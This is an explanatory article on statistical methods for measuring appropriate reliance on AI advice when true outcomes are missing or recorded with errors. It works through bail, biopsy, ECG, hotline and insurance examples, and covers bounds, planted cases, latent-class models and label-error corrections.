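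Weighting can recover the true rate of 50% here because surgeons biopsy some patients with negative readings, whereas refused applicants in the earlier loan example never had an outcome. Researchers should calculate the weights separately for each combination of advice and final reading, because surgeons may be more willing to biopsy a patient whose scan the AI flagged, even if the radiologist disagreed.

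That extra willingness can also distort a comparison of results before and after a hospital introduces AI. In the example of 1,000 scans, suppose the AI's warnings lead surgeons to biopsy 160 patients with negative readings instead of 80, and they find 20 cancers instead of four. The radiologists' uncorrected sensitivity falls from 96% to 83% (100/120) because the biopsies reveal more of the cancers they were already missing. Their readings haven't changed, but the hospital might conclude that they had become careless.

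Advice has affected real decisions enough that introducing it is likely to change whose outcomes are observed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. When a court introduces such recommendations, it will observe the behaviour of released people whom its judges would previously have detained. The people with known outcomes after the change are therefore not comparable to those with known outcomes before it.

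Advice can also affect the AI itself if developers retrain it on records it helped create. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example that can be read as a lending decision. All applicants would repay, but the model accepts only the tenth of them who share a certain feature. Because everyone it accepts repays, retraining raises the scores of people with that feature. In this simple model, one group's score can rise only if the other's falls, so retraining also pushes the score of the other 90% as low as possible. A loan officer who overrode the model's advice and lent to them would be right every time, but without such overrides there would be no record that these applicants repay. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training the model against the worst outcomes that rejected applicants might plausibly have had. In their lending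 experiments, this worked nearly as well as knowing every applicant's outcome.

### A model that ranked untested patients backwards

Selective testing can cause a model to rank patients in the wrong order, as well as exaggerate its accuracy. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome. This syndrome is a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart and includes heart attacks. Some forms show clearly on an ECG, while others may not show at all. Doctors can confirm it only by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do for a minority of patients.

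A patient with a normal ECG usually has this test only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Among patients with normal ECGs, those who are tested are therefore much more likely to have the disease than those who aren't. In the following hypothetical example, 10% of patients with normal ECGs and 40% of those with abnormal ECGs have the disease.

| ECG | Patients | Tested | Disease among tested patients | Disease among untested patients |
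|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 100 | 80 (80%) | 20 of 900 (2%) |
| Abnormal | 1,000 | 800 | 320 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

A model that learns only from tested patients will conclude that a normal ECG is more dangerous than an abnormal one. Among the untested patients, the opposite is true. Schubert and colleagues express the mechanism with Bayes' rule. If a is the probability that doctors test a patient who has the hidden form of the disease, and b the probability that they test a patient who does not, then for patients with the same ECG:

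Odds of hidden disease among tested patients = overall odds × a / b

Odds of hidden disease among untested patients = overall odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

For normal ECGs in the table, a is 80/100 and b is 20/900, so selecting patients for testing multiplies the odds by 36. For abnormal ECGs, doctors test sick and healthy patients equally often, so the odds do not change. In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, the problem worsened as doctors selected patients more carefully or as more of the disease was invisible on the ECG.

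Schubert and colleagues then trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had the catheter test. The models predicted who would have a stent or bypass operation within 10 days, which served as a proxy for the disease. The researchers measured performance by the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient with the outcome than to one without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Among tested patients, the models achieved 0.74 to 0.77. For untested patients, the researchers used death and other serious heart problems within 30 days as the outcome, and the models achieved 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

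The two groups had different outcomes, so not all of the fall is due to selective testing. A serious heart problem within 30 days is also an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis. But a second experiment, which used the same outcome and the same untested patients for every model, supports selective testing as an explanation. Schubert and colleagues trained models on a Chinese collection of ECGs from 18,909 patients, all of whom had the catheter test. Models trained to recognise forms of the disease that show on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71 among the untested emergency patients. A model trained to recognise unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31.

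Part of that reversal may have occurred because the patients without unstable angina in the Chinese collection included people with obvious heart attacks, so a model could identify unstable angina partly by the absence of heart-attack signs. This effect would also result from training only on patients whom doctors had chosen to test, but it is a simpler explanation because it does not require the hidden symptoms in the formula.

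A hospital that scored its doctors only on tested patients would find that these models gave useful advice and count many overrides as under-reliance. Among untested patients, a doctor who ignored the models' rankings would usually have been right. Weighting the tested patients would not reveal this, because the ECG does not show the symptoms that led doctors to test them. Schubert and colleagues therefore recommend training models only on forms of disease detectable from their inputs, and evaluating them on all the patients for whom doctors will use them.

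## Measuring reliance when no outcome is ever observed

For some decisions, such as a company's choice between two strategies, nobody ever learns the right answer, whereas courts find out how released defendants behave and hospitals find out what a biopsy shows. To judge whether people should have followed AI advice when the right answer is never known, researchers have to make assumptions in place of the missing labels, and the more they assume, the more precise their answer will be.

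### What switching alone implies

In the running example, people switch to the advice in 600 of the 1,000 disagreement cases. Suppose a researcher has no labels but knows that the advice is right in 800 cases. At most 200 switches can be to wrong advice, because the advice is wrong in only 200 cases. There could also be no such switches, since all 600 could be among the 800 cases where the advice is right. The over-reliance rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

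The remaining switches, between 400 and 600 of them, are to right advice. Dividing by 800 gives a RAIR between 50% and 75%.

For the general formulas, let s be the share of disagreement cases in which people switch and p the share in which the advice is right:

max(0, s − p) / (1 − p) ≤ over-reliance rate ≤ min(s, 1 − p) / (1 − p)

max(0, s + p − 1) / p ≤ RAIR ≤ min(s, p) / p

The two rates are also linked, because s = p × RAIR + (1 − p) × over-reliance rate. In the example, RAIR is 75% if the over-reliance rate is 0%, and 50% if the over-reliance rate is 100%. The same data could therefore come from people who reject all of the wrong advice and accept three quarters of the good advice, or from people who accept all of the wrong advice and half of the good advice.

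This is the method of bounds, which Duncan and Davis published in 1953. Social scientists use it when they know totals for an area but not what each person did. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to narrow the bounds, and both apply to reliance.

One approach is to calculate the bounds separately for smaller groups and add them up. Suppose the researcher knows how often the AI is wrong in each of three types of case.

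| Type of case | Cases | Advice wrong | Switches | Fewest switches to wrong advice | Most switches to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Difficult | 300 | 120 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Routine | 600 | 30 | 490 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 600 | 30 | 110 |

In unfamiliar cases, people switch 80 times but the advice is right only 50 times, so at least 30 switches must be to wrong advice. In difficult cases, people switch only 30 times, so they can have accepted at most 30 of the AI's 120 errors. Dividing the cases into groups helps most when people follow the AI much more or much less often than it is right.

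The other way is to assume the direction of a difference but not its size. For example, a researcher might assume that people switch to correct advice at least as often as they switch to wrong advice.

| What the researcher assumes | Over-reliance rate | RAIR |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right in 800 of the 1,000 cases | 0% to 100% | 50% to 75% |
| Also, people switch to right advice at least as often as to wrong advice | 0% to 60% | 60% to 75% |
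| The AI's accuracy in each of the three groups | 15% to 55% | 61% to 71% |
| The AI's accuracy in each group, and the same direction within each group | 15% to 38% | 65% to 71% |

Elzayn and colleagues used county totals to compare Covid-19 vaccination rates among Democrats and Republicans. The method of bounds alone could not rule out equal rates. They then assumed that the difference between the parties within counties ran in the same direction as the difference between counties with more and fewer supporters of each party. With this assumption, the range of possible gaps between the parties was about 67% narrower, and Democrats had the higher rate. They supported the assumption with individual records for about a million people. A reliance researcher could similarly use cases with known answers to check the direction of a difference, even if there were too few to estimate its size.

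It would be risky to assume that people switch to right advice more often than to wrong advice. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw plain advice switched to both almost equally often. If an AI's mistakes were more persuasive than its correct answers, people would switch to wrong advice more often.

The AI's accuracy is also hard to know without labels. The accuracy measured in a developer's tests is usually too high to use for disagreement cases, because an AI tends to be right less often when a person disagrees with it. If the researcher knows only that the advice is right in 70% to 90% of disagreement cases, RAIR could be anywhere from 43% to 86%. If the researcher knows nothing about the AI's accuracy, both rates could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

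### Planted cases

A researcher can mix cases with known answers in with the real ones and measure reliance on those. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors in the answers of language models to see whether people rely on correct answers more than on incorrect ones, and whether they check what they read. A study with planted cases could work as follows:

1. Make or find cases whose answers are certain. A lawyer can insert a contradictory clause into a sound contract, and a radiologist can choose old scans for which an operation later confirmed the diagnosis.
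2. Write both right and wrong advice for each case, and show each participant one of the two at random. The cases with wrong advice are then no harder, on average, than the cases with right advice.
3. Model the wrong advice on mistakes the AI really makes, with the same format and apparent confidence. An answer reversed at random may be too easy to reject.
4. Scatter the planted cases thinly among the real ones. Afterwards, ask some participants to pick them out. If they do better than chance, the planted cases look different.

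In a real workplace, someone also has to stop decisions about planted cases before they affect anyone.

To measure an over-reliance rate of about 20% to within 10 percentage points, a researcher needs at least 62 independent decisions in which the participant initially disagrees with wrong advice. If participants initially disagree with wrong advice 70% of the time, the researcher needs to plant about 90 cases with wrong advice.

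These rates apply to real cases only if people respond to planted and real cases in the same way. They may not, because a planted error may be cruder than a real one, or participants who notice several errors may become more careful. Planted cases also differ from the cases the study is about because their answers must be known. A manager who spots a false tax deadline in an AI's report may still accept poor advice about whether to expand abroad.

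The real cases provide a partial check on whether the switch rates from planted cases carry over. Suppose participants switch in 70% of the planted cases where the advice is right and in 20% of those where it is wrong. If they behave the same way in real cases, they must switch in between 20% and 70% of them. If they switch in 75%, the planted rates do not carry over.

A switch fraction inside that range also gives an estimate of the AI's accuracy:

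p = (s − over-reliance rate) / (RAIR − over-reliance rate)

With a switch fraction of 60%, this is (60 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 80%. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator again, with people's switching as an imperfect test of whether the advice is right. The estimate depends heavily on the planted rates. If people switched to right advice 65% of the time in real cases, instead of 70%, the AI's accuracy would be 89%.

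If the researcher already knows the AI's accuracy, the planted rates have to predict the observed switch fraction. A match is still weak evidence, because different pairs of rates can predict the same fraction. With an accuracy of 80%, rates of 70% when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong predict a switch fraction of 60%, but so do rates of 65% and 40%. Real cases whose answers become known later would be better evidence, if there are any.

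### Latent-class models

If several people judge the same cases, their pattern of agreement contains information about how accurate they are. A latent-class model treats the right answer in each case as a hidden category and estimates each rater's error rates along with it. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979, which works in steps:

1. Begin with a guess about each case, such as the majority vote.
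2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how often each rater is wrong when the answer is yes and when it is no.
3. Use these error rates to calculate the probability of each answer in every case, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, using these probabilities as weights, until the results stop changing.

The basic model assumes that raters make errors independently. For example, if the true answer is yes, one rater's mistake must not make another's more likely.

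Even then, the data have to contain enough information. Two raters who answer yes or no can produce four combinations of answers. Their shares add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns (the share of cases in which the true answer is yes, and two error rates for each rater), so many different solutions would fit the data equally well.

In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how a second population solves this problem. Suppose two doctors examine patients at a specialist clinic, where the disease is common, and at a general practice, where it is rare. If each doctor has the same error rates in both places, the second population adds three numbers but only one unknown.

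| Design | Independent numbers in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two raters, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three raters, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Three raters, two populations | 14 | 8 |

With six numbers and six unknowns, researchers have no data left to test the assumptions. They also have to assume that the raters do better than chance, because the data would look the same if every true answer were reversed and each rater's accuracy and error rates were swapped.

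### Why the model needs initial decisions

The AI and a person's final decision are poor choices for the two raters, although most workplaces record both. A person who has seen the advice copies some of the AI's errors, and the resulting agreement raises the model's estimates of how accurate both are. If the person always followed the AI, they would agree in every case and the model would estimate an error rate of zero for both.

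Less extreme copying also causes estimation errors. Suppose half of the patients at a clinic and a tenth of those at a general practice have a disease. A doctor working alone is right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, for both sick and healthy patients. Their errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor adopts the AI's answer half the time, at random. The table shows what the two-population model would estimate from a very large sample.

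| Quantity | True value | Estimate from initial decisions | Estimate from final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Doctor's initial accuracy | 80% | 80% | – |
| Doctor's final accuracy | 85% | – | 90% |
| Patients with the disease at the general practice | 10% | 10% | 15% |

When fitted to final decisions, the model overestimates the accuracy of both the AI and the doctors who use it. Researchers therefore need the decisions doctors made before seeing the advice. Even these may not be independent of the AI's advice, because the AI may have been trained on labels from similar doctors or may tend to err on the same difficult patients.

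### From error rates to reliance

Researchers cannot use a participant's initial decision to tell which switches to the AI's advice were right, because it differs from the advice in every case where a switch is possible. They can get a third opinion from a colleague of the participant who judges the same cases without seeing the advice. After estimating the colleague's error rates with a latent-class model, they can treat the colleague's answers as imperfect labels and correct for the errors by inverting the matrix of error rates.

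Suppose the colleague in the running example is right 80% of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong. The colleague sides with the AI in 456 of the 600 cases in which the participant switched. The participant therefore switched to right advice in (456 − 0.2 × 600)/0.6 = 560 cases and to wrong advice in the remaining 40. The same calculation for the other 400 cases gives 160 with wrong advice. The advice was therefore wrong in 200 cases, and the participant switched in 40 of them, so the over-reliance rate is 20%.

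This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the colleague's errors are unrelated to the participant's choices. Without that assumption, the over-reliance rate could be anywhere from 0% to 92%, even if the colleague is still 80% accurate. The colleague disagreed with the AI in 144 of the 600 switches. If the colleague was wrong in all 144 and right in the rest, no switch was to wrong advice. If the colleague was right in all 144 but also agreed with the AI in 40 switches where its advice was wrong, 184 switches were to wrong advice.

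A more accurate colleague would help far more. If the colleague were right 98% of the time, the same reasoning would put the over-reliance rate between 17% and 27%.

*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives bounds of this kind for medical tests. In one study, a rapid Covid-19 test missed 15.4% of the infections found by a laboratory test. If the laboratory test detects 90% of infections and never gives a false alarm, the rapid test's true miss rate is between 20% and 23.9%, however the two tests' errors are related. Obradović narrows such bounds by assuming that when the reference test is wrong, the new test is more likely than not to make the same mistake. This assumption is plausible when both tests use the same kind of sample, and may also be when two doctors read the same blurred X-ray.

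### Expert agreement as a substitute for truth

When experts nearly always make the same decision in one kind of case, a researcher might treat that decision as correct. Most organisations have only one expert's decision for each case, so they cannot measure agreement directly. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) estimate agreement by training a model to predict experts' decisions. They count the experts as consistent if the model predicts a decision with at least 95% probability and the prediction does not depend on the habits of one or two people. They then train a second model on the experts' decisions in those cases and on recorded outcomes in the rest.

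De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on 46,544 calls to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its screening tool. A model trained only to predict placement in care often gave low priority to families for whom an investigator later confirmed the allegations or offered services. Adding the consistent decisions improved the model's precision for these families and kept most of its ability to predict placement. This suggests that hotline workers recognised dangers that did not appear in the placement records. However, the evidence is not fully independent of the workers' views, because investigators from the same child-welfare system decided which allegations to confirm.

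The method assumes that consistent experts are right, and De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that this cannot be tested with the data. They show the danger of this assumption in simulations of nurses and doctors deciding which emergency patients need priority. The table shows how well each model ranked patients by need, on the same scale as the ECG models, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Simulated experts | Model trained on outcomes only | Model that also learns from consistent experts |
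|---|---|---|
| Very accurate on some patients, random on others | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| All wrongly turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method still works when bias affects most decisions about women, because the experts' decisions remain unpredictable enough for the model to use recorded outcomes instead. But when every expert turns away every woman, the bias looks like perfect agreement. A large change in the share of women given priority can be a warning sign, but it does not prove bias, since men and women may have different needs.

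De-Arteaga and colleagues designed their method for training AI. In a reliance study, if the experts and the AI shared a bias, participants who resisted it would score worse. Suppose the AI learned from biased decisions, and experts make the same mistake as the AI in 100 of the running example's 200 cases of wrong advice. Participants reject the advice in 80 of those 100 cases. With the experts' view as the label, these 80 good decisions are counted as under-reliance, RAIR falls from 70% to 64%, and the AI appears to be right in 900 cases.

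Using consensus as the label also causes a problem when the participants are experts themselves. If they give the consensus answer 95% of the time and the AI gives it 90% of the time, independently, the AI's advice would be labelled wrong in 68% of their disagreements. Such a study could show whether experts hold to a shared view, but it would contain little advice for them to learn from. The researcher also has to establish the consensus from decisions made before the AI was introduced, because experts who all follow the same AI will also agree with each other.

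### Randomly varied advice

By randomly assigning the advice people see, researchers can measure its influence without knowing the right answer. Suppose people choose between two building sites, A and B, and then see advice for one of them, picked at random. When the advice goes against their first choice, 20% of those who chose A switch to B, and 70% of those who chose B switch to A.

| If the better site is | Over-reliance rate | RAIR |
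|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 20% |

Because the advice was randomly assigned, comparing the two groups' final choices shows how much it changed people's minds. It does not show whether the change was an improvement, since people could have chosen A because they recognised good advice or because a bad argument persuaded them.

The one exception is when both groups switch equally often. If both switched 45% of the time, the over-reliance rate and RAIR for this question would both be 45%, whichever site was better. The researcher would then know that people did not distinguish right advice from wrong, even without knowing which advice was right.

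### Testing whether choices are coherent

Contradictory decisions can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose participants see each case twice, several weeks apart, with the same advice but the details in a different order. If each case has only one right answer and participants answer differently in 20% of these pairs, at least 10% of their decisions must be wrong. The true error rate could still be as high as 90%, because people can make the same mistake both times.

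Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, develops a more detailed test for decisions under uncertainty, using a standard from decision theory. A decision-maker assigns a probability and a value, called a utility, to each possible result of an option. The option's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and the decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected utility. The probabilities and utilities are the decision-maker's own, so they may differ from anyone else's.

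Helzner measures how closely choices follow this rule with a number called α (alpha). If option r has expected utility η(r), then:

Probability of choosing r = exp(α × η(r)) / sum of exp(α × η) over all options

When α is zero, the decision-maker chooses at random, and as α rises, they choose the best option more often. For example, if one of two options is better by 0.1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, someone with an α of 20 chooses it 88% of the time.

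Helzner tried the method on two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the model was given two to four insurance claims from a pool of 30 and had to choose the one that most needed investigation. There was no list of correct choices. Asking specialists for one would have been expensive, and the list would have depended on which specialists took part. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

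GPT-4o's choices became less coherent as the temperature rose. Its α fell by an estimated 24.6 per unit of temperature (90% interval 6.7 to 52.4). Claude showed no clear trend, but the test could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. The result therefore does not show that the two models differ.

The estimates also depend on how the method represents beliefs. Each model first wrote an assessment of every claim, and software converted these texts into numbers. A change in α could come from the assessments, the choices or the conversion. Helzner therefore uses α to compare conditions within one experiment and warns against treating it as a general score for rationality.

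Researchers could use the same approach to test whether AI advice makes people's choices more coherent. But a rise in α would not show that people relied on the AI appropriately. If an AI consistently overestimated the risk of fraud, someone who followed all its advice could be perfectly coherent and still send the wrong claims to investigators. People might also tire or change their approach while making 300 choices.

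### Long answers that are partly right

A language model's answer to a question about a rent dispute may contain a correct explanation of the law, the wrong deadline and a sensible suggestion to send a letter. The user might accept the explanation, correct the deadline and ignore the suggestion. A single label for the whole answer and a single record of whether the user accepted it would miss these differences. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model may also present arguments for both sides without recommending either, and that a user may accept a model's argument but not its conclusion.

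Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of an answer people use. One measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, usually divided by the length of the text. It needs no label, but it counts every change equally. Correcting a medicine dose from 50 mg to 5 mg deletes only one character but may prevent serious harm. Someone who rewrites a whole answer in their own words may also keep all its mistakes. Measures of similarity in meaning handle rewording better, but they may still score two texts that differ only in a dose as almost identical.

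Another proposal is to record acceptance separately for each part of an answer. To calculate reliance rates, a researcher could ask people to write down their views before seeing the answer, then split the answer into separate claims and leave out those the person had already made. Suppose 10 new claims remain, seven right and three wrong, and the person adopts five of the right claims and two of the wrong ones. By analogy with the usual rates, RAIR is 5/7, or 71%, and the over-reliance rate is 2/3, or 67%. A study that recorded only whether the person used the answer would not show how many right and wrong claims they adopted.

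The rates depend on how the researcher divides the answer into claims. If a wrong deadline appears in three sentences, counting it three times would exaggerate its importance. Claims may also depend on each other, so that a person who accepts one false premise also accepts five conclusions that follow from it. Omissions are even harder to measure, because a user cannot accept or reject a warning that the model left out.

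Splitting an answer into claims also separates those that experts can check from those they cannot. Experts can check statements about deadlines and doses, but not whether a tenant will be happier after moving. Suppose experts can check 600 of a study's 1,000 new claims and find that 120 are wrong. People adopted 24 of those 120, an over-reliance rate of 20%. They also adopted 240 of the 400 claims that nobody can check. If those 240 were all right and the 160 rejected claims were all wrong, the overall rate would be 24/280, or 9%. If the 240 were all wrong and the 160 all right, it would be 264/360, or 73%. Reporting 20% for the checkable claims and a range of 9% to 73% for all claims is more informative than applying the 20% to all of them.

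Reliance is also hard to measure in conversations, because the user and the model respond to each other. A user may ask whether to accept a job, adopt the model's suggestion to think mainly about salary, and then reach a decision that looks like their own. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking what people adopt from one turn to the next, and whether early suggestions shape later decisions. With logs alone, a researcher cannot separate the model's influence from what the user would have thought anyway. The researcher could measure that influence by randomly varying the first suggestion, so that some users begin with salary and others with working hours, and comparing their final decisions.

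## Correcting for several errors at once

Court records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and they omit some of the misconduct by defendants the judge released. A researcher who corrects for only one of these errors may conclude that AI advice helped when it did harm.

### Unrecorded misconduct in the bail example

In the earlier example of a trial that randomised AI advice, the judge released 700 of 1,000 people without advice, and the records showed misconduct by 140 of them. With advice, the judge released 650 of 1,000, and the records showed misconduct by 110. The method of Ben-Michael and colleagues, which cancels out the unknown behaviour of people who received bail, gave a gain of one percentage point, on the assumption that the records were complete.

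If the records omit 20% of misconduct cases but include no false ones, the 140 recorded cases are 80% of the actual total, which is 175.

| | Without advice, 20% missed | With advice, 20% missed | With advice, 30% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 650 | 650 |
| Recorded misconduct | 140 | 110 | 110 |
| Actual misconduct (false negatives) | 140/0.8 = 175 | 110/0.8 = 137.5 | 110/0.7 = 157.1 |
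| No misconduct (true negatives) | 525 | 512.5 | 492.9 |
| Change in false negatives | – | −37.5 | −17.9 |
| Change in false positives (fall in true negatives) | – | +12.5 | +32.1 |
| Change in all errors | – | −25 | +14.3 |

If the records miss 20% of misconduct in both groups, the advice reduces the error rate by 2.5 points instead of 1. If they miss 20% without advice and 30% with it, the advice raises the error rate by about 1.4 points.

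Gaps in the records don't cancel out even when they are equal with and without advice. A 20% gap hides 35 cases without advice and 27.5 with it, a difference of 7.5. Each hidden case counts twice because it is a false negative that looks like a true negative, so the gain grows by 2 × 7.5 = 15 errors per 1,000.

With u₀ as the share of misconduct that the records miss without advice and u₁ as the share they miss with it, the general formula for this example is:

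Change in errors per 1,000 cases = 2 × [110/(1 − u₁) − 140/(1 − u₀)] + 50

When u₀ is 20%, the gain disappears once u₁ reaches 26.7%. If the records miss no misconduct without advice, the gain disappears once they miss 4.3% of misconduct with advice.

The next table shows what a study would report in the 20% and 30% scenario after different corrections.

| Correction | Apparent effect of the advice |
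|---|---|
| None | Misconduct among released people falls from 20.0% to 16.9% |
| Unrecorded misconduct only | Misconduct among released people falls from 25.0% to 24.2% |
| Missing outcomes only | The judge's error rate falls by 1.0 point |
| Both | The judge's error rate rises by 1.4 points |

Either correction alone leaves the advice looking helpful.

### Why recording might differ between the groups

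People under close supervision have more rules to break and more chances of being caught. The Center for Effective Public Policy's *Pretrial Monitoring* (2025) warns that monitoring can therefore increase violations and sanctions. In Dane County, pretrial caseworkers saw the risk scores only for the group with advice and could use them to set supervision levels, according to the research organisation MDRC (2023).

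The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. If caseworkers checked less often on people with low scores, the records would miss more misconduct in the group with advice, as in the example above. If high scores led caseworkers to supervise more closely, the records would miss less misconduct in that group. If the records missed 20% of misconduct without advice and 10% with it, the true gain would be 5.6 points, and a study that used the records without correction would understate it.

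Evidence on the effects of closer pretrial supervision is mixed. *Use of risk assessments in pretrial supervision decision-making and associated outcomes* examined 1,505 defendants in four jurisdictions and found that more frequent monitoring was associated with more recorded misconduct at every risk level. Closer monitoring may have detected more misconduct, but officers may also have monitored some people more closely for reasons not reflected in their risk level. MDRC's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Varying Intensities of Pretrial Supervision* found similar rates of court appearance and new arrests under lighter and heavier supervision.

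The choice of outcome may explain part of the difference. A court knows who missed a hearing regardless of how closely they were supervised, but it learns of many technical violations (breaches of release conditions) only if an officer discovers them. *Technical Violations and Their Effects on Pretrial/Bond Supervision Outcomes* cites federal figures showing that 19% of released defendants had recorded misconduct, and that 90% of this misconduct was technical violations. A study that counted such violations would be much more vulnerable to differences in supervision than the Dane County trial, which tracked missed court dates and new crimes.

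Small differences in recording matter because the effects of advice also tend to be small. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Medical cost as a proxy for need

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, study labels whose error rates depend on the decision. Their main example comes from Obermeyer and colleagues' audit of an algorithm that helped choose patients for a programme of extra medical care. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need. The audit assumed that enrolling in the programme affected neither cost nor need.

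Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed the audit's public data and measured need by the number of active chronic conditions. They split cost and need into high and low at the 55th percentile, the threshold for recommending patients to the programme.

| Patients | Number | Low need but high cost (false positive rate) | High need but low cost (false negative rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
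| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| All | 48,784 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The rates for all patients almost match those for patients outside the programme, because 99% of patients were outside it. Among enrolled patients, cost exaggerated need much more often, and missed it much less often, than among other patients. This is consistent with closer medical attention leading to more spending on patients with the same conditions.

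The data do not prove that explanation, because nobody randomised enrolment, and a programme that selects patients by predicted cost will tend to enrol expensive patients whatever their need. The public data are also synthetic, generated by software to imitate the original records while protecting privacy. When Guerdan and colleagues ran the public data through the same software again, the rates for enrolled patients hardly changed (0.65 and 0.14), which suggests that the software did not create the difference.

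### How the correction works

Guerdan and colleagues want to predict the true outcome under a particular decision, such as whether a patient would have a heart attack if not enrolled. For each decision t, α is the share of people without the true outcome whom the proxy wrongly marks as having it, and β is the share of people with the true outcome whom the proxy misses. For people with recorded features x:

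Proxy rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate)

Their method then makes two changes to the way a model learns from past cases. Normally, software adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, the penalty for a prediction that differs from the label. The first change replaces this penalty with a **surrogate loss**, which has the right average even though the labels contain errors. If L₁ is the penalty when the outcome occurs and L₀ the penalty when it does not, the surrogate is:

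Penalty when the proxy is yes = [(1 − α)L₁ − βL₀] / (1 − α − β)

Penalty when the proxy is no = [(1 − β)L₀ − αL₁] / (1 − α − β)

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk and the penalty is the squared error, so L₁ is 0.36 and L₀ is 0.16. If the proxy misses 20% of true cases and gives no false alarms, the surrogate penalty is 0.41 when the proxy is yes and 0.16 when it is no. For people who truly have the outcome, the average is 0.8 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.36, the same penalty that correct labels would give. This is the matrix inversion described earlier, applied to penalties instead of counts.

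The second change corrects for **past selection**, using weights as in the earlier biopsy example. Each person who received decision t has this weight:

Weight = overall share who received decision t / share of people with the same features who received it

If judges release 80% of defendants overall but only 40% of those with a certain kind of file, each released person with that kind of file counts as two.

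The error rates α and β are usually unknown. Guerdan and colleagues calculate them from **anchors**, which are groups whose true rate the researcher knows from other evidence:

- A minimum anchor is a group with no risk, such as patients whom a highly reliable test has cleared. The proxy rate in this group equals α.
- A maximum anchor is a group certain to have the outcome, such as patients with a disease that a biopsy confirmed. The proxy rate in this group equals 1 − β.
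- A base-rate anchor is the true average for everyone, perhaps from research on undiagnosed heart attacks.

Any two of these are enough, unless both supply the same number. Suppose the records show heart attacks in 5% of patients who certainly had none, so α is 5%. If 10% of all patients truly had one and the records show 12%, then 12% = (1 − β) × 10% + 5% × 90%, and β is 25%. If an audit had already measured α, adding a minimum anchor would not help, because it also supplies α. The researcher also needs separate anchors for each decision, unless the error rates for one of the decisions are already known.

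### Full and partial corrections compared

Guerdan and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew every true outcome. The models predicted what would happen without an intervention. The table shows their accuracy with 60,000 cases.

| What the model corrects for | Proxy misses 40% of true cases | 20% errors in each direction | 40% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 55% | 47% |
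| Label errors only (trained on true outcomes) | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| Effect of the decision only | 51% | 75% | 62% |
| Both, without weights for past selection | 67% | 68% | 69% |
| Both, with weights | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| Both, with weights and estimated error rates | 69% | 67% | 65% |
| No correction needed (true outcomes under no intervention) | 77% | 77% | 77% |

With known error rates, the full correction did much better than either partial correction when the errors were in one direction. When errors were equally common in both directions, ignoring them did slightly better than the full correction. Equal errors pull every predicted risk towards 50% but not past it, so ignoring them makes the predicted risks wrong without changing the best yes-or-no prediction.

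In these three settings, the full method was 5 to 10 points less accurate when it had to estimate the error rates. It still outperformed both partial corrections when the errors ran in one direction, but by a smaller margin. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that adding selective labels to their simulations of a flawed outcome made every model that learned from outcomes less accurate.

Guerdan and colleagues then used data from two real randomised experiments, one on access to public health insurance in Oregon and one on job training. They added label errors to the untreated group and made the training data less representative, then compared each model's estimate of the treatment's effect with the experimental result. When the error rates were known, the fully corrected model came close to one trained on correct labels. The weights for past selection made little difference here.

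Models that ignored the treatment always estimated an effect near zero. These estimates looked accurate for insurance, where the true effect was 1.5 percentage points, but not for job training, which reduced unemployment by 7.7 points. A partial correction can therefore look accurate in a test just because the true effect happens to be small.

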